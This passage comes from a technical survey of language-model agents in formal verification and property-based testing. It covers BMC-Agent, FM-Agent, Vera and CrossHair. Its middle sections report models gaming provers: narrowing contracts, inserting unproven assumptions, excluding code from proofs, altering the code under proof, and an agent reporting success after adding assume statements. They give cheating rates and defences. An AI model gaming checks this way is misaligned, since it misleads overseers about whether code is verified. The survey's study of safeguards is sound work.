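1. A model proposes the precondition that `p` is not null.
2. CBMC finds a counterexample in which `p` is not null but fewer than four bytes are readable, so `p[3]` lies outside the buffer.
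3. The tool searches the callers and finds none that can pass such a pointer.
4. The model tightens the precondition to `valid_range(p, 0, 4)`, which means that all four bytes are readable. A solver checks that the known callers satisfy it.
5. CBMC checks the function again and finds no counterexample. When it checks the callers, a stub with the new contract replaces `read_u32`.

The callers in the example are two functions from a packet parser that Sun and colleagues constructed. `parse_packet` rejects packets shorter than eight bytes and then reads the first four bytes. `decode_header` reads a count from the next four bytes, rejects the packet if 8 + 4 · count exceeds its length, and then reads that many four-byte numbers, starting at position 8. The last number ends at position 8 + 4 · count − 1, which is inside the packet.

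The length test uses 64-bit arithmetic, and the proof depends on that. In 32 bits, a count of 1073741824 would make 4 · count wrap around to 0, so the packet would pass the test and the loop would read far past the packet's end.

All of this assumes that the buffer is as long as the length passed to `parse_packet`. Other programs can call `read_u32` and `parse_packet` too, and they might pass a short buffer or a false length, so a search of the callers can show only that no caller in the project triggers the failure. Sun and colleagues point out that whether such a failure counts as a security bug depends on what the library promises its users.

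### The four validation stages

BMC-Agent doesn't report a counterexample as a bug straight away. It first applies up to four stages of validation:

1. **Callee feasibility.** The tool replaces the stubs with the real functions, fixes the inputs to the values in the counterexample and runs the checker again. If the failure disappears, a stub caused it.
2. **Input reachability.** The tool takes one caller at a time and asserts that it never passes these values. If the checker finds a counterexample to that assertion, it has found a way to pass them. The tool repeats this up the chain of callers.
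3. **Dynamic replay.** A model writes a program that calls the function at the top of the chain. The tool compiles and runs this program, and a crash counts only if it happens during or after the call to the suspect function.
4. **Realism audit.** Fixed rules reject known kinds of false alarm. A model then reads the contract, the counterexample and the surrounding code and judges whether the failure could occur in the real system. An impossible hardware state, for example, makes it unrealistic.

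Input reachability treats each link in the chain separately, so it can accept a chain whose links never occur together in one execution. A crash during replay rules this out, because the program ran the whole chain. However, the replay runs on the researchers' computer rather than the target hardware, so it can miss bugs that appear only on the real device. The realism audit is harder to rely on because, apart from the fixed rules, it is a model's opinion.

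### When tightening a contract hides a bug

If validation rejects a counterexample, a model proposes an extra clause for the precondition or for a stub's postcondition. The disappearance of the counterexample is no evidence that the clause is right, because any sufficiently narrow precondition would have the same effect. Sun and colleagues therefore define when a refinement is admissible. Let P be the current precondition, Δ the new clause and s the rejected input. The refinement must be

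- effective: s does not satisfy P ∧ Δ;
- satisfiable: some input satisfies P ∧ Δ;
- non-deleting: every other counterexample still satisfies P ∧ Δ, unless validation has classified it as spurious;
- justified: no known caller can pass an input that violates Δ.

The conditions for a stub's postcondition are similar. There, justified means that the real function never returns a value that the new clause excludes.

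BMC-Agent does not enforce the non-deleting condition. The condition covers every possible counterexample, but the checker returns only some of them, so the tool can't determine what else a new clause removes.

Suppose that the function `share` rounds up by mistake, has no precondition yet, and is only called with one person in the project. The prover reports a crash for `share(10, 0)`, and the model adds the clause `people == 1`. This clause meets the other three conditions, because it excludes the reported input, some inputs satisfy it, and every caller satisfies it. But it also excludes `share(10, 3)`, which returns 4 and pays out too much. The clause `people >= 1` would have excluded the crash and kept `share(10, 3)` as a counterexample. If somebody later calls `share` with three people, the prover will report a bug in the new caller, and the rounding error will stay hidden.

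Sun and colleagues prove that an admissible refinement keeps every counterexample that a known caller and the real called functions can produce. This guarantee depends only on the justified condition, so it holds despite the gap. The refinement could still exclude inputs that only future or outside callers would supply.

### What BMC-Agent found in VibeOS

VibeOS has about 15,000 lines of C. BMC-Agent analyzed 600 of its functions and produced 3,670 counterexample records, which it merged into 785 groups by function and type of failure. Of these groups, 161 reached the realism audit and 43 became candidate bugs in the final report. The researchers read the source code for each candidate and confirmed 21 bugs in 13 functions.

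The tool rejected 95 proposed tightenings in 611 refinement iterations, or roughly one every six iterations. Models evidently propose bad refinements often enough that their proposals need an independent check.

The whole run took 14.1 hours of computing time and cost an estimated $0.15 per function. The estimate is rough because only 43% of the model calls had usage records, and the researchers assumed the rest cost the same on average.

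About half of the candidates were real bugs, which is a manageable rate of false alarms. The number of bugs that the tool missed is unknown because nobody has a full list of the bugs in VibeOS. The tool's own developers confirmed the real ones. Their Linux results had an outside check, since kernel maintainers have merged 14 of the 42 fixes that the team proposed.

Sun and colleagues also removed parts of the tool and ran it on 47 functions that contained 11 of the confirmed bugs.

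| Configuration | Candidates | Confirmed bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Full tool | 26 | 11 |
| Without dynamic replay | 18 | 7 |
| Without realism audit | 11 | 1 |
| With fixed checker settings | 6 | 2 |

Removing the audit, which filters out false alarms, left fewer candidates because the audit's reasons also guide the repair of the contract, after which the checker can find a different counterexample. With fixed settings, the tool could no longer choose which checks to run on each function or which called functions to include.

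The comparison favors the full tool because the researchers counted only bugs that the full tool had already found, so any new bug found by a reduced version would not count.

If the prover finds no counterexample, the function has passed only the checks that a model selected for it, within the bounds the model selected. BMC-Agent records a success with no checked conditions as inconclusive, but a reader of its reports still needs to know which checks and bounds were used.

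### FM-Agent and the faults that a solver misses

FM-Agent also derives contracts from callers, but a language model does the checking as well. Ding, Wang and Chen (2026), in *FM-Agent*, start at a program's entry points and work down to the functions they call. The contracts are in English. If caller i guarantees Pᵢ before a call and needs Qᵢ afterwards, the combined contract is, in outline,

P = P₁ ∨ … ∨ Pₙ and Q = Q₁ ∧ … ∧ Qₙ.

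Taken literally, this formula can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose one caller passes only positive numbers and expects the same number back, while another passes only negative numbers and expects the sign to change. No function can meet both expectations for the same nonzero input. Writing the postcondition as (P₁ ⟹ Q₁) ∧ (P₂ ⟹ Q₂) avoids the problem. Ding and colleagues offer the formula only as the basic idea and leave the merging to the model.

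A bug in a C compiler written by Claude shows why a contract should take a function's callers into account. The faulty function recognizes the keywords of C. To save time, it first rejects any word that doesn't begin with one of 16 characters, which wrongly excludes the keyword `nullptr`. When a model wrote a contract from the function's body, it copied this rule, so the function satisfied the contract. The contract based on the callers required the function to recognize every keyword, which exposed the bug.

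FM-Agent's model reasons through the code in blocks and reports a possible bug where the result doesn't imply the postcondition. The tool then generates up to ten tests to reproduce the failure and drops the report if none does. Ding and colleagues report 522 new bugs in systems of up to 143,000 lines. The model's reasoning can be wrong, so the absence of a report doesn't prove that a function is free of bugs.

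Sun and colleagues ran FM-Agent on VibeOS too. It produced 120 candidates, of which they confirmed 20, or 17%, compared with 49% for BMC-Agent.

| Type of bug | FM-Agent | BMC-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers out of range | 11 | 13 |
| Invalid pointers, reads or writes | 2 | 7 |
| API contracts and order of operations | 6 | 0 |
| Packet formats | 1 | 1 |
| All confirmed bugs | 20 | 21 |

In the API-contract bugs, a function breaks the documented rules for its use. One VibeOS function that plays sound returns 0, the code for success, even if sending the data fails halfway through. A bounded model checker can find this bug only if a postcondition covers failures, because the bug involves no invalid memory access or overflow. A language model that reads the code and its documentation may find it without a postcondition.

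The totals are not directly comparable, because FM-Agent reports at most one bug per function and BMC-Agent can report several. FM-Agent found bugs in 20 functions and BMC-Agent in 13, with only four in common. Together they found bugs in 29 functions, which is a good reason to run both. The comparison did not measure whether FM-Agent could reproduce its bugs with tests, because the available version of FM-Agent had no equivalent of BMC-Agent's replay.

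### Sending the counterexample back to the model

When the code is wrong, the model that wrote it can try to repair it. A program gives the model the failing input, the result and the contract clause that the result violates. The model edits the function, and the prover checks the whole contract again. This repeats until the proof succeeds or the budget runs out.

For the faulty `max`, the message would be that [−1] returned 0 although no element equals 0. A good repair initializes `m` to the first element. Adding a special case for [−1] is a poor repair. It would pass a test with that array, but the prover would return another counterexample, such as [−2].

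Feedback from a prover can help a great deal. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that uses such feedback for Dafny programs, and reports verified solutions for 56.4% of a new set of competition-style tasks, compared with 11.6% when GPT-5.5 wrote its answer directly. Yang and colleagues gave models existing Rust functions and asked only for the proofs. Sonnet 4.5 eventually proved 81% of the 849 tasks, but only 3% on its first attempt.

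Some provers, such as Verus, the Rust prover in Yang and colleagues' experiments, identify the condition they could not prove but don't provide a counterexample, so the model has to diagnose the failure itself. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had an agent sort the failed checks by cause: a bug in the code, a missing contract, a loop invariant that was too weak, a missing specification of which data stays unchanged, or a problem too hard for the prover. The agent tried simple repairs, such as a more precise precondition, before it gave the solver more time.

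### How a check can pass while the code stays wrong

A model that is allowed to edit the whole file can end the repair loop without fixing the function. Each of these edits makes the proof of the faulty `max` succeed, but the function still returns 0 for [−1].

| Edit | Why the check passes |
|---|---|
| Narrower precondition: every element is zero or more | The contract no longer allows [−1] |
| Weaker postcondition: no element exceeds the result | 0 is greater than −1, and nothing requires an element to equal the result |
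| Added assumption before the return: some element equals `m` | The prover discards every run in which this is false |
| Instruction to leave the function out of the proof | The prover never examines the body |

The first edit resembles BMC-Agent's change to `read_u32`, but BMC-Agent was reconstructing a contract that nobody had written, and it checked the new condition against the callers. The contract for `max` came from a request that includes negative numbers, so the model should not narrow it. The same objection applies to any automatic repair that edits only the contract, such as SpecPylot's, because it can never fix the program.

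*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) gives a real example of an added assumption. The function should return true only if every number in a list is below a threshold. The model's loop was correct, but Verus needed a loop invariant to prove it. The model instead copied the claim about all elements into an `assume` statement after the loop, and Verus accepted it. The same statement would also have made Verus accept an incorrect loop that skipped the last element.

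Sometimes the task is only to add a proof to code that must stay as it is. *DafnyPro* (2026) shows a model changing a line of the program from `b := a+1` to `b := a`, apparently because the altered program was easier to prove. The resulting proof did not apply to the original program.

A model can also claim that the contract is wrong. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) lets a model declare a property false, since some of the properties in its collection are. The model can use this option to avoid a hard proof. In one run, a second model reviewed and rejected such a claim, and the first model then proved the property.

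### How often models do this

Yang and colleagues provide the clearest figures. They gave models a tool that detects forbidden edits, and they also measured what happened without it.

| Model | Tasks with cheating, without the detection tool |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 2% |

When the models had the tool and were told to use it before finishing, all three rates fell below 1.5%. The remaining cases tended to occur when a model could not find a proof. The models were from 2025 and the tasks only asked for proofs of existing code, so the rates may differ for newer models or for models that also write the code.

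Most of the evidence from 2026 describes individual incidents, not how often they occur. Philipp used agents based on GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8 to write security software in Ada. Early in the project, an agent could not prove some checks in an encryption module, so it added `pragma Assume` statements that made the prover accept the checks. It then reported success, but a human reviewer noticed the statements. After Philipp prohibited them, the agent began marking many parts of the code as outside the proof.

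Results are poor when a model also writes the contract and the only test of success is whether the prover accepts it. According to *Spec-Harness*, 25.7% of the verified contracts in its experiments scored zero on every measure of quality. Houdini, an older method that doesn't use a language model, had the highest share of successful proofs, but most of them relied on preconditions that no valid input satisfies. So selecting contracts by whether they pass is enough to produce weak ones, even without any intention to cheat.

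Coding tasks checked by tests instead of proofs have the same problem. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that, across three benchmarks, safeguards reduced the share of tasks that agents solved by exploiting the check from 28.57% to 0.56%. The share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

### Protecting the contract and the proof

The simplest protection is to prevent the model from changing the contract. In one experiment, Strelbytska and colleagues asked models to return only the body of a proof. Their program then inserted it into the original file, so nothing else that a model wrote could affect the task. If a model must return a complete program, a checker can extract the contract and compare it with the original. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires an exact match, which also rules out stronger preconditions.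 For a bounded proof, the limits on loops and input sizes need the same protection, since a model could otherwise lower them until the counterexample disappears.

A second check looks for unproven assumptions. In Verus these include `assume`, `admit`, new axioms and the label `external_body`, which makes the prover accept a function's contract without checking its body. The check has to compare the file with the original, because the original may deliberately include some assumptions. A complete ban isn't always possible. Philipp's software needs unproven code to communicate over a network, so he relied on written instructions and human review to decide which code could legitimately go unproven.

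The final proof should run from clean sources, in a place that the model could not change. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) describes such a check for the proof assistants Rocq and Lean. The check confirms that the theorem statement is unchanged and rejects extra imports, which could hide new definitions of familiar terms. It then compiles the file alone in an empty directory and compares the assumptions behind the theorem with an approved list. Strelbytska and colleagues go further by using separate user accounts for the model that writes the proof, the model that reviews it and the program that accepts it. Only the accepting program can add a proof to the main version.

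These checks can also shape how a model learns. Ma and colleagues trained models with the score

s = Ω − A − 3B + 2V.

Ω is the weighted share of the required conditions that the prover proved, from 0 to 1. A is 1 if the contract changed, B is 1 if the proof contains a forbidden assumption, and V is 1 if the prover accepts everything and A and B are both 0. Otherwise each is 0.

| Submission | Score |
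|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original contract | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Accepted by the prover, but with a changed contract | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Forbidden assumption | −2 or lower |

A genuine partial proof never scores below a fake complete one. The researchers fix the list of required conditions before the model starts so that the model cannot raise Ω by adding trivial conditions, such as a loop invariant that is just "true".

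A protected contract still needs a procedure for corrections, because the model may be right that the contract is wrong, as it was about [1, 1] in Atmosphere. The model should be able to submit a counterexample and a proposed change, but a person should decide whether to accept the change. A reviewing model can filter out weak claims first. Strelbytska and colleagues instruct their reviewing model to work through each claimed counterexample independently.

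None of these safeguards can supply a condition missing from the contract. In Philipp's project, an agent wrote code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote access, and swapped two of the values that go into each encryption key. The prover confirmed every condition it was given, but those conditions only ruled out crashes and similar errors. The connection to OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation, appeared to work until the first encrypted message, which the two programs could not exchange correctly.

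## Testing the contracts that the prover leaves open

Sometimes a prover produces neither a proof nor a counterexample, because the solver returns `unknown` or times out. The programmer can then simplify the problem for the prover, or test the function and accept weaker evidence.

### After an `unknown` or a timeout

It helps to start by having the prover check each clause of a postcondition separately, because often only one causes trouble. For a sorting function, "in order" needs only comparisons, while "a permutation of the input" involves counting, so a prover may settle the first clause but not the second.

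The programmer can then replace the hard clause with a simpler, equivalent one. For example, checking that eight elements are sorted takes 28 comparisons if each element is compared with every later one, but only seven if neighbours are compared. A weaker clause may also be easier to prove, but then somebody has to test whatever it leaves out, such as whether a greatest common divisor divides both inputs.

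Another option is to move the hard calculation into its own function. The prover can then check the remaining code using the new function's contract, and only the new function needs tests. However, the proof of the remaining code then depends on a contract that only tests support.

Lowering the bound can also change what kind of problem the solver faces. The postcondition of `share` multiplies two unknowns, the payment and the number of people. With three people, it becomes

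each · 3 ≤ total < (each + 1) · 3,

which multiplies an unknown only by a constant. Twenty such checks, for one to twenty people, cover every total for groups of up to twenty. Larger groups are left for the tests.

### One contract for proofs, tests and runtime checks

Tests can use the contract that the prover could not settle. The sorting contract consists of two Python functions, `pre` and `post`, and a short wrapper can evaluate them around each call:

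```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

def checked_sort(s):
    assert pre(s)
    before = list(s)
    result = sort_numbers(s)
    assert post(before, result)
    return result

@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_sort(s):
    checked_sort(s)
```

The variable `before` keeps a copy of the list in case `sort_numbers` changes it. A program that calls `checked_sort` gets a runtime check. The test in the last three lines calls the same wrapper on generated lists. Nobody has to work out the expected answers, because `post` checks whether each result is right. Testers call such a rule a test oracle. A prover can take the same two conditions as its goal.

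| Use of the contract | When the precondition is false | When only the postcondition is false |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The prover ignores the input | The prover reports a counterexample |
| Test | The test discards the input | The test fails |
| Runtime check | The program reports a bug in the caller | The program reports a bug in the function |

Some tools already use the same contract for proofs and runtime checks. As King explains, groovy-verify reads the annotations that Groovy programmers write for runtime checks. HAMR's *How GUMBO Contracts are Translated to Verus Contracts to Support Formal Verification* describes a similar arrangement for embedded software, with the Rust prover Verus and executable checks. HAMR's developers recommend using both. Verus checks the code against the contract, while tests can also expose mistakes in the contract and in the components that the proof assumes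 are correct.

Some contracts can't run as written. A program can't check a condition for every whole number, so the executable version has to restrict the condition to a range.

### How much random tests can show

The faulty `max` fails only when every element is negative. If the elements are uniformly random 32-bit numbers, half of them are negative, so tests on ten-element arrays expose the fault about once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times. In general, if a fault affects a fraction p of the inputs, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ.

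| Inputs that fail | Chance per test | Tests for a 95% chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Arrays of 10 negative numbers | 1 in 1,024 | About 3,070 |
| Arrays of 20 negative numbers | 1 in 1,048,576 | About 3.1 million |
| A single 32-bit value | 1 in 4,294,967,296 | About 12.9 billion |

One million random tests would have only about a 0.023% chance of hitting the single bad value. Running that function once on each of the 4.3 billion values is a better choice than random testing, because it takes a third of the number of tests given in the table and is certain to find the fault.

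Usually nobody knows p, and the only evidence is that n tests passed. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set the chance of n passes to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded. After 1,000 passes, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of 1,000 passes in a row would be less than 5%.

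After one million passes, the limit on the failure rate is three in a million, which still allows about 12,900 bad inputs among all 32-bit values. The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If somebody tests `max` on randomly chosen prices, which are never negative, a million passes are good evidence for prices but not for temperatures, which can be negative. The limit also doesn't help against an attacker, who can look for the bad inputs and send only those.

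### Property-based testing

Numbers drawn uniformly from a large range are often bad test inputs. The faulty sorting function from earlier, `sorted(set(s))`, drops repeated numbers. Only about one in 95 million lists of ten uniformly random 32-bit numbers contains a repeat, so ordinary random testing would almost certainly miss this bug. If the numbers come from 0 to 9 instead, all but about one in 2,800 lists contain a repeat, and the first test will probably expose the bug.

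In property-based testing, the programmer states a property, such as `post`, and describes the allowed inputs. A tool then generates inputs, favouring those that often cause trouble, such as empty lists, zeros, repeated values and numbers at the ends of the allowed range. For example, a generator that regularly tries the smallest allowed number can easily catch the absolute-value function that fails only on −2147483648, which uniform sampling would probably miss. QuickCheck, a Haskell tool from 2000, made the method popular, and Hypothesis is the widely used Python version.

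When a test fails, the tool shrinks the input by removing elements or replacing numbers with smaller ones. It reruns the test after each change and keeps the change if the test still fails. A failing list such as 48, −7, 310, −7 can shrink to 0, 0, which makes the problem with repeated numbers obvious.

The programmer still has to choose the generator carefully, especially when the precondition is restrictive. For example, binary search requires a sorted array, but ten different numbers in random order have only a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of being sorted. Generating random arrays and discarding the unsorted ones would therefore waste nearly all of the work. The programmer can avoid this waste by sorting each array before the test.

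Even a good generator will rarely satisfy a condition such as `x == 305419896`, but a solver can derive the value from the comparison. CrossHair can serve as a backend for Hypothesis, so the programmer can keep the same property test and use an SMT solver to look for inputs that follow each execution path. Its developers consider this much more effective at finding bugs than an older option that ran Hypothesis from within CrossHair, though they give no figures. The solver can still get stuck on the operations that made the proof difficult, so it makes sense to run the ordinary generator too.

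### Turning a failed proof into a test

A failed proof attempt sometimes supplies a test input. The solver often has a specific counterexample even when AutoProof's message is only a vague "may be violated." Huang and colleagues' tool Proof2Test extracts the counterexample's values and writes an executable test. For their function that stops one element early, the solver first produced an array of 11,800 elements. Proof2Test had the solver generate more counterexamples until it produced the two-element array 0, 1, which a programmer can follow by hand.

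This minimization is similar to shrinking, except that it checks each smaller candidate with the prover instead of running a program. It took fewer than four extra prover runs on average and usually reduced integer values by more than 80%. Of 125 minimized values, 108 were between −2 and 2. In a preliminary evaluation on 20 Eiffel programs, the whole process took less than half a second on average.

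If the generated test fails, the counterexample is real. The test is worth keeping because it will detect the same bug if a later edit brings it back.

If the test passes, it shows only that the function is right for that one input, and the contract is still open for all the others. Huang and colleagues found that this happened in a small proportion of cases, usually because the specification was incomplete. The corrected `max` with its incomplete loop invariant is an example. If the prover times out, it may provide no values to turn into a test.

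The same tool can produce tests for a function that has no known bug. It uses a technique called Seeding Contradiction, which inserts a claim that is always false into each branch of the code. The prover can't prove the claim, so it returns an input that reaches the branch. For the absolute-value function, the inputs are one negative number and one number that is zero or more. Finding an input that reaches a branch is often easier than proving the postcondition, so the technique may work where the proof failed.

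The resulting tests execute every reachable branch. Generating them took about half a second for a typical small program, roughly 500 times faster than AutoTest, an Eiffel tool that generates inputs at random. But executing a branch once is a low standard for code with loops, so Huang and colleagues also generated tests for repeated passes. With up to five passes, the tests found 86.1% of the faults in their example programs. Allowing up to eight added only about 3% and took more than an hour for nested loops. These programs were small, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones.

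### Agents that write the tests

Property-based tests take effort to write, and a language model can do much of the work. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a prompt with six steps:

1. Determine whether the target is a file, a module or a single function.
2. Read its documentation and source code.
3. Propose properties that the documentation, the code or its callers support.
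4. Write Hypothesis tests for them.
5. Run the tests, and examine both failures and passes. A failure may be a false alarm, and a pass may come from a test that checks nothing.
6. Write a bug report if the evidence is convincing.

The fifth step can reveal bugs that a passing test hides. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* describes a test that passed at first. The agent looked at it again, noticed that it had wrapped the whole test in code that catches errors, and removed the wrapping. The test then failed and exposed a real bug.

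The agent used Claude Opus 4.1 to examine 933 modules from 100 Python packages and wrote 984 bug reports, at a total cost of $5,474. Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 reports. They judged 56% to be valid bugs (95% interval: 42% to 70%) and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. The two reviewers often disagreed before they discussed the cases, so even experts may find it hard to say what counts as a bug in somebody else's library.

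Maaz and colleagues calculate a cost of $9.93 per valid bug. The true cost may be slightly higher, because the sample came from the 80% of reports that a model had scored highest. If none of the remaining reports were valid, the cost would be about $12.40, which is still cheap. A stricter scoring system was better at picking out valid reports. Of the 21 reports with a perfect score, 18 were valid.

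One bug was in NumPy, the main numerical library for Python. A function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution should never return a negative number, but sometimes did because of rounding errors. A function in another project was meant to split a dictionary into pieces. The agent tested whether combining the pieces would give back the original dictionary and found that the function returned the first piece over and over. The maintainers of both projects accepted the researchers' patches.

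The agent had to guess the contracts, and some guesses were wrong. For example, it assumed that a function for calculating the date of Easter should always return a Sunday. The maintainers replied that the non-Sunday dates were intended, because the function can use a different calendar. A written contract would avoid this kind of false alarm, since the agent would only need to write a generator for the allowed inputs. Hypothesis now offers the agent as a ready-made command for Claude Code.

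An agent's bug reports can't be used to measure how many bugs it misses. To measure this, *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 365 bugs planted in 40 Python libraries. The bugs were ones that the libraries' own tests did not detect and that typical random inputs rarely trigger. When instructed to write property-based tests, the agents found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the most, and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%.

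The prompt greatly affected how many bugs Opus 4.8 found. When it only asked for a test that fails, the model found 39.3% of the bugs, because it usually stopped after the first one. Nearly all of the improvement over that figure came from telling the model to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documented specification. A prompt for testing an open contract should therefore ask for tests of every clause.

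Jing and colleagues also examined a sample of the bugs that the property-based tests missed. In 31% of these cases, the agent had told Hypothesis to discard the inputs that trigger the bug. In another 31%, the generator's range didn't include them. Either mistake lets the test pass despite the bug, so a person should read the generator before relying on the result. The benchmark can't show how many bugs an agent would miss in ordinary code, because the researchers removed problems that two of the models had found easy.

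### Vera's runtime fallback

Vera, a programming language by Alasdair Allan for language models to write, builds the division between proof and runtime check into its compiler. Every function must have a precondition, a postcondition and a list of its effects, such as network access. Vera has no variable names. `@Int.0` is the most recent whole number, `@Int.1` is the one before it, and so on. In Vera, `share` could look like this:

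```
public fn share(@Int, @Int -> @Int)
  requires(@Int.1 >= 0)
  requires(@Int.0 >= 1)
  ensures(@Int.result * @Int.0 <= @Int.1)
  ensures(@Int.1 < (@Int.result + 1) * @Int.0)
  effects(pure)
{
  @Int.1 / @Int.0
}
```

`@Int.1` is the total and `@Int.0` is the number of people, because the indices count back from the last parameter. The compiler gives the contract to Z3. If Z3 finds a proof, Vera lists the condition as "Tier 1". If Z3 can't decide it, the program still compiles, and the condition becomes a "Tier 3" runtime check. That could happen here, because the postcondition multiplies unknowns.

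Vera can also test the undecided contracts before release. According to Vera's language reference, Z3 generates inputs that satisfy the precondition, and Vera runs each function on up to 100 of them by default. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to these tests because the solver doesn't draw inputs at random, so 100 passes don't put a 3% limit on the failure rate. Vera skips generic functions and functions with complex parameter types or preconditions that Z3 can't express. It also doesn't generate floating-point infinities or the value "not a number", which often cause bugs.

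Vera's command for checking contracts reports how many conditions it proved and how many it left as runtime checks. The project's README from April 2026 shows this count for only one program, a division function with four proven conditions. It gives no total for the 33 example programs in the repository. It also includes results from VeraBench, a set of 50 programming problems, but these measure whether the generated programs run correctly, not how many contracts Z3 can prove.

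The division function also shows that a required contract may not be informative. It divides its second argument by its first, so a call with 2 and 10 returns 5. Many callers would expect the opposite order. The postcondition repeats the expression in the body, so it would hold whichever order the programmer had intended. A Vera function may even have the postcondition `true`, which every result satisfies.

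### What a runtime check cannot prevent

A runtime check can stop a wrong result from spreading, but the user still doesn't get the right one. In some programs, such as one that controls a machine, stopping may be as dangerous as continuing. The programmer therefore has to decide in advance what the program should do when a check fails. For example, a sorting program could fall back on a slower function that people already trust.

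A postcondition check also runs only after the function has finished. If a function calculates each person's share and sends the payments before it returns, the check can detect that the function paid out twelve cents from a sum of ten, but it can't reverse the payments. It is safer to calculate the payments in one function, check the result, and then send the money in another function. If a function never returns, its postcondition check never runs.

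Some checks are too slow to leave on. Binary search needs at most 20 passes for a million elements, but checking its precondition that the array is sorted takes 999,999 comparisons. A program that checked this on every call would lose the speed advantage of binary search. It could instead check the order once, when it builds the array, if nothing changes the array afterwards.

Vera's fallback to runtime checks also has gaps. The language reference lists a few places where the compiler should prove that a number isn't negative but adds no runtime check if the proof fails. When a runtime check does fail, the program should record the input so that a programmer can turn it into a permanent test.

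## Measuring what share of contracts is proven

When a prover has checked many contracts, people usually want a single number for the result. The proven share is the fraction of a stated set of contracts for which the prover completed its search and found no counterexample:

proven share = contracts with a completed search and no counterexample / all contracts in the set.

If the prover times out on a contract, or the contract has only passed tests, the contract counts toward the total but not as proven. Excluding the timeouts raises the share even though the prover has proven nothing new.

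The share of contracts proven is the number proven divided by the number in the set. For example, Granberry and colleagues cite a project in which a language model wrote proofs that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries cannot crash. The proven share would be 239 divided by the number of entry points the model attempted.

### A CrossHair experiment with 5,406 contracts

Granberry's team ran CrossHair on functions from 11 existing open-source Python web applications, including the chat program Zulip, and reported an outcome for every contract. The applications total 1,156,044 lines of code. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the contracts but not the functions, so the results show how well a prover handles ordinary code, not how often a model writes correct functions.

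The 5,406 functions are not a random sample. The model listed the functions that seemed worth a contract, and a script ranked them by risk and kept at most 800 per application. Zulip, the largest application, got a second batch of 800.

Most of these functions are hard to check because they depend on a database. For example, a function might look up an order in a shop's database, subtract the discount from the subtotal and return the balance. The lookup sends a query outside Python to the database, which can't handle CrossHair's unknowns.

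The model therefore wrote a stub for each kind of database call. The researchers had the stub return an unknown order that satisfies the rules the model found in the project. A stub that always returned the same order would let CrossHair explore only one case, and an unrestricted stub would produce orders that no real database contains. If a function receives an order as an argument, a plugin fills in each field when the function first reads that field. The plugin also creates related objects, such as the customer who placed the order, up to three levels deep.

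CrossHair had 30 seconds for each condition and normally up to 300 seconds for each function, or up to 900 for functions with several postconditions. To measure the effect of the stubs, the researchers ran the same contracts in three environments.

| Environment | Functions that CrossHair could execute | Share of 5,406 |
|---|---|---|
| CrossHair alone | 243 | 4.5% |
| Web framework started, as for the project's own tests | 1,595 | 29.5% |
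| Framework, database stubs and generated objects | 4,394 | 81% |

A function counts as executed if CrossHair checked a postcondition on at least one complete path or reported a violation. CrossHair alone could not execute any function in three of the applications, because their modules can't load without the web framework. CrossHair can't prove anything about a function it can't run, so without the extra environment it could have proven at most 4.5% of the contracts, however much time it had.

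With the full environment, the outcomes were as follows.

| Outcome | What happened | Share of 5,406 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhausted | CrossHair explored every path, and every condition held | 3.6% |
| Bounded | At least 25 paths passed, but the search didn't finish | 28.6% |
| Shallow | Between 1 and 24 paths passed, but the search didn't finish | 10.0% |
| Refuted | CrossHair reported a violation or a crash | 39.1% |
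| Blocked | No path reached a postcondition check | 18.7% |

In this table, the potentially misleading label "bounded" means that the search was incomplete. Only the exhausted functions belong in the numerator of the proven share.

The number of paths checked is also a poor measure of how close a search came to finishing. A function counts as shallow if CrossHair stopped after nine of its ten paths, but a function with thousands of paths counts as bounded once 25 of them have passed. Searches often failed to finish because there were too many paths, or because the function worked with text patterns, dates, hashes or code written in C.

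After a script had removed obvious tool errors, an auditing agent examined CrossHair's reports and judged that 241 of the 2,113 refuted functions had real bugs. It classed another 1,281 reports as false alarms, for example because a stub had returned a row that the real database could never contain. The remaining 591 came from tool errors or from failures inside installed libraries.

The experiment settled few contracts. CrossHair exhausted the search for 3.6% of the functions and found what the auditor considered a real bug in 4.5%, leaving the other 92% unresolved.

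### One set of proofs, several shares

The exhausted functions number about 195, which is 3.6% of 5,406. The share changes if somebody divides the same 195 by a smaller set.

| Set of functions | Size | Proven share |
|---|---|---|
| All functions with a contract | 5,406 | 3.6% |
| Functions without a real bug, according to the audit | 5,165 | About 3.8% |
| Functions that CrossHair could execute | 4,394 | About 4.4% |
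| Executed functions without a reported violation | 2,281 | About 8.5% |

The 3.6% figure is right for readers who want to know how much of the chosen code has a completed check. A developer of CrossHair might prefer 4.4%, because it separates the search from the problem of getting the code to run. Both are useful if the report states which set each percentage is calculated from.

The 8.5% is harder to defend because it leaves out refuted functions, and most of the refutations were false alarms. Many of the excluded functions may therefore satisfy their contracts. One could argue for leaving out functions that do break their contracts, since no prover can prove those contracts, but removing only the 241 functions with apparent bugs raises the share by just 0.2 percentage points.

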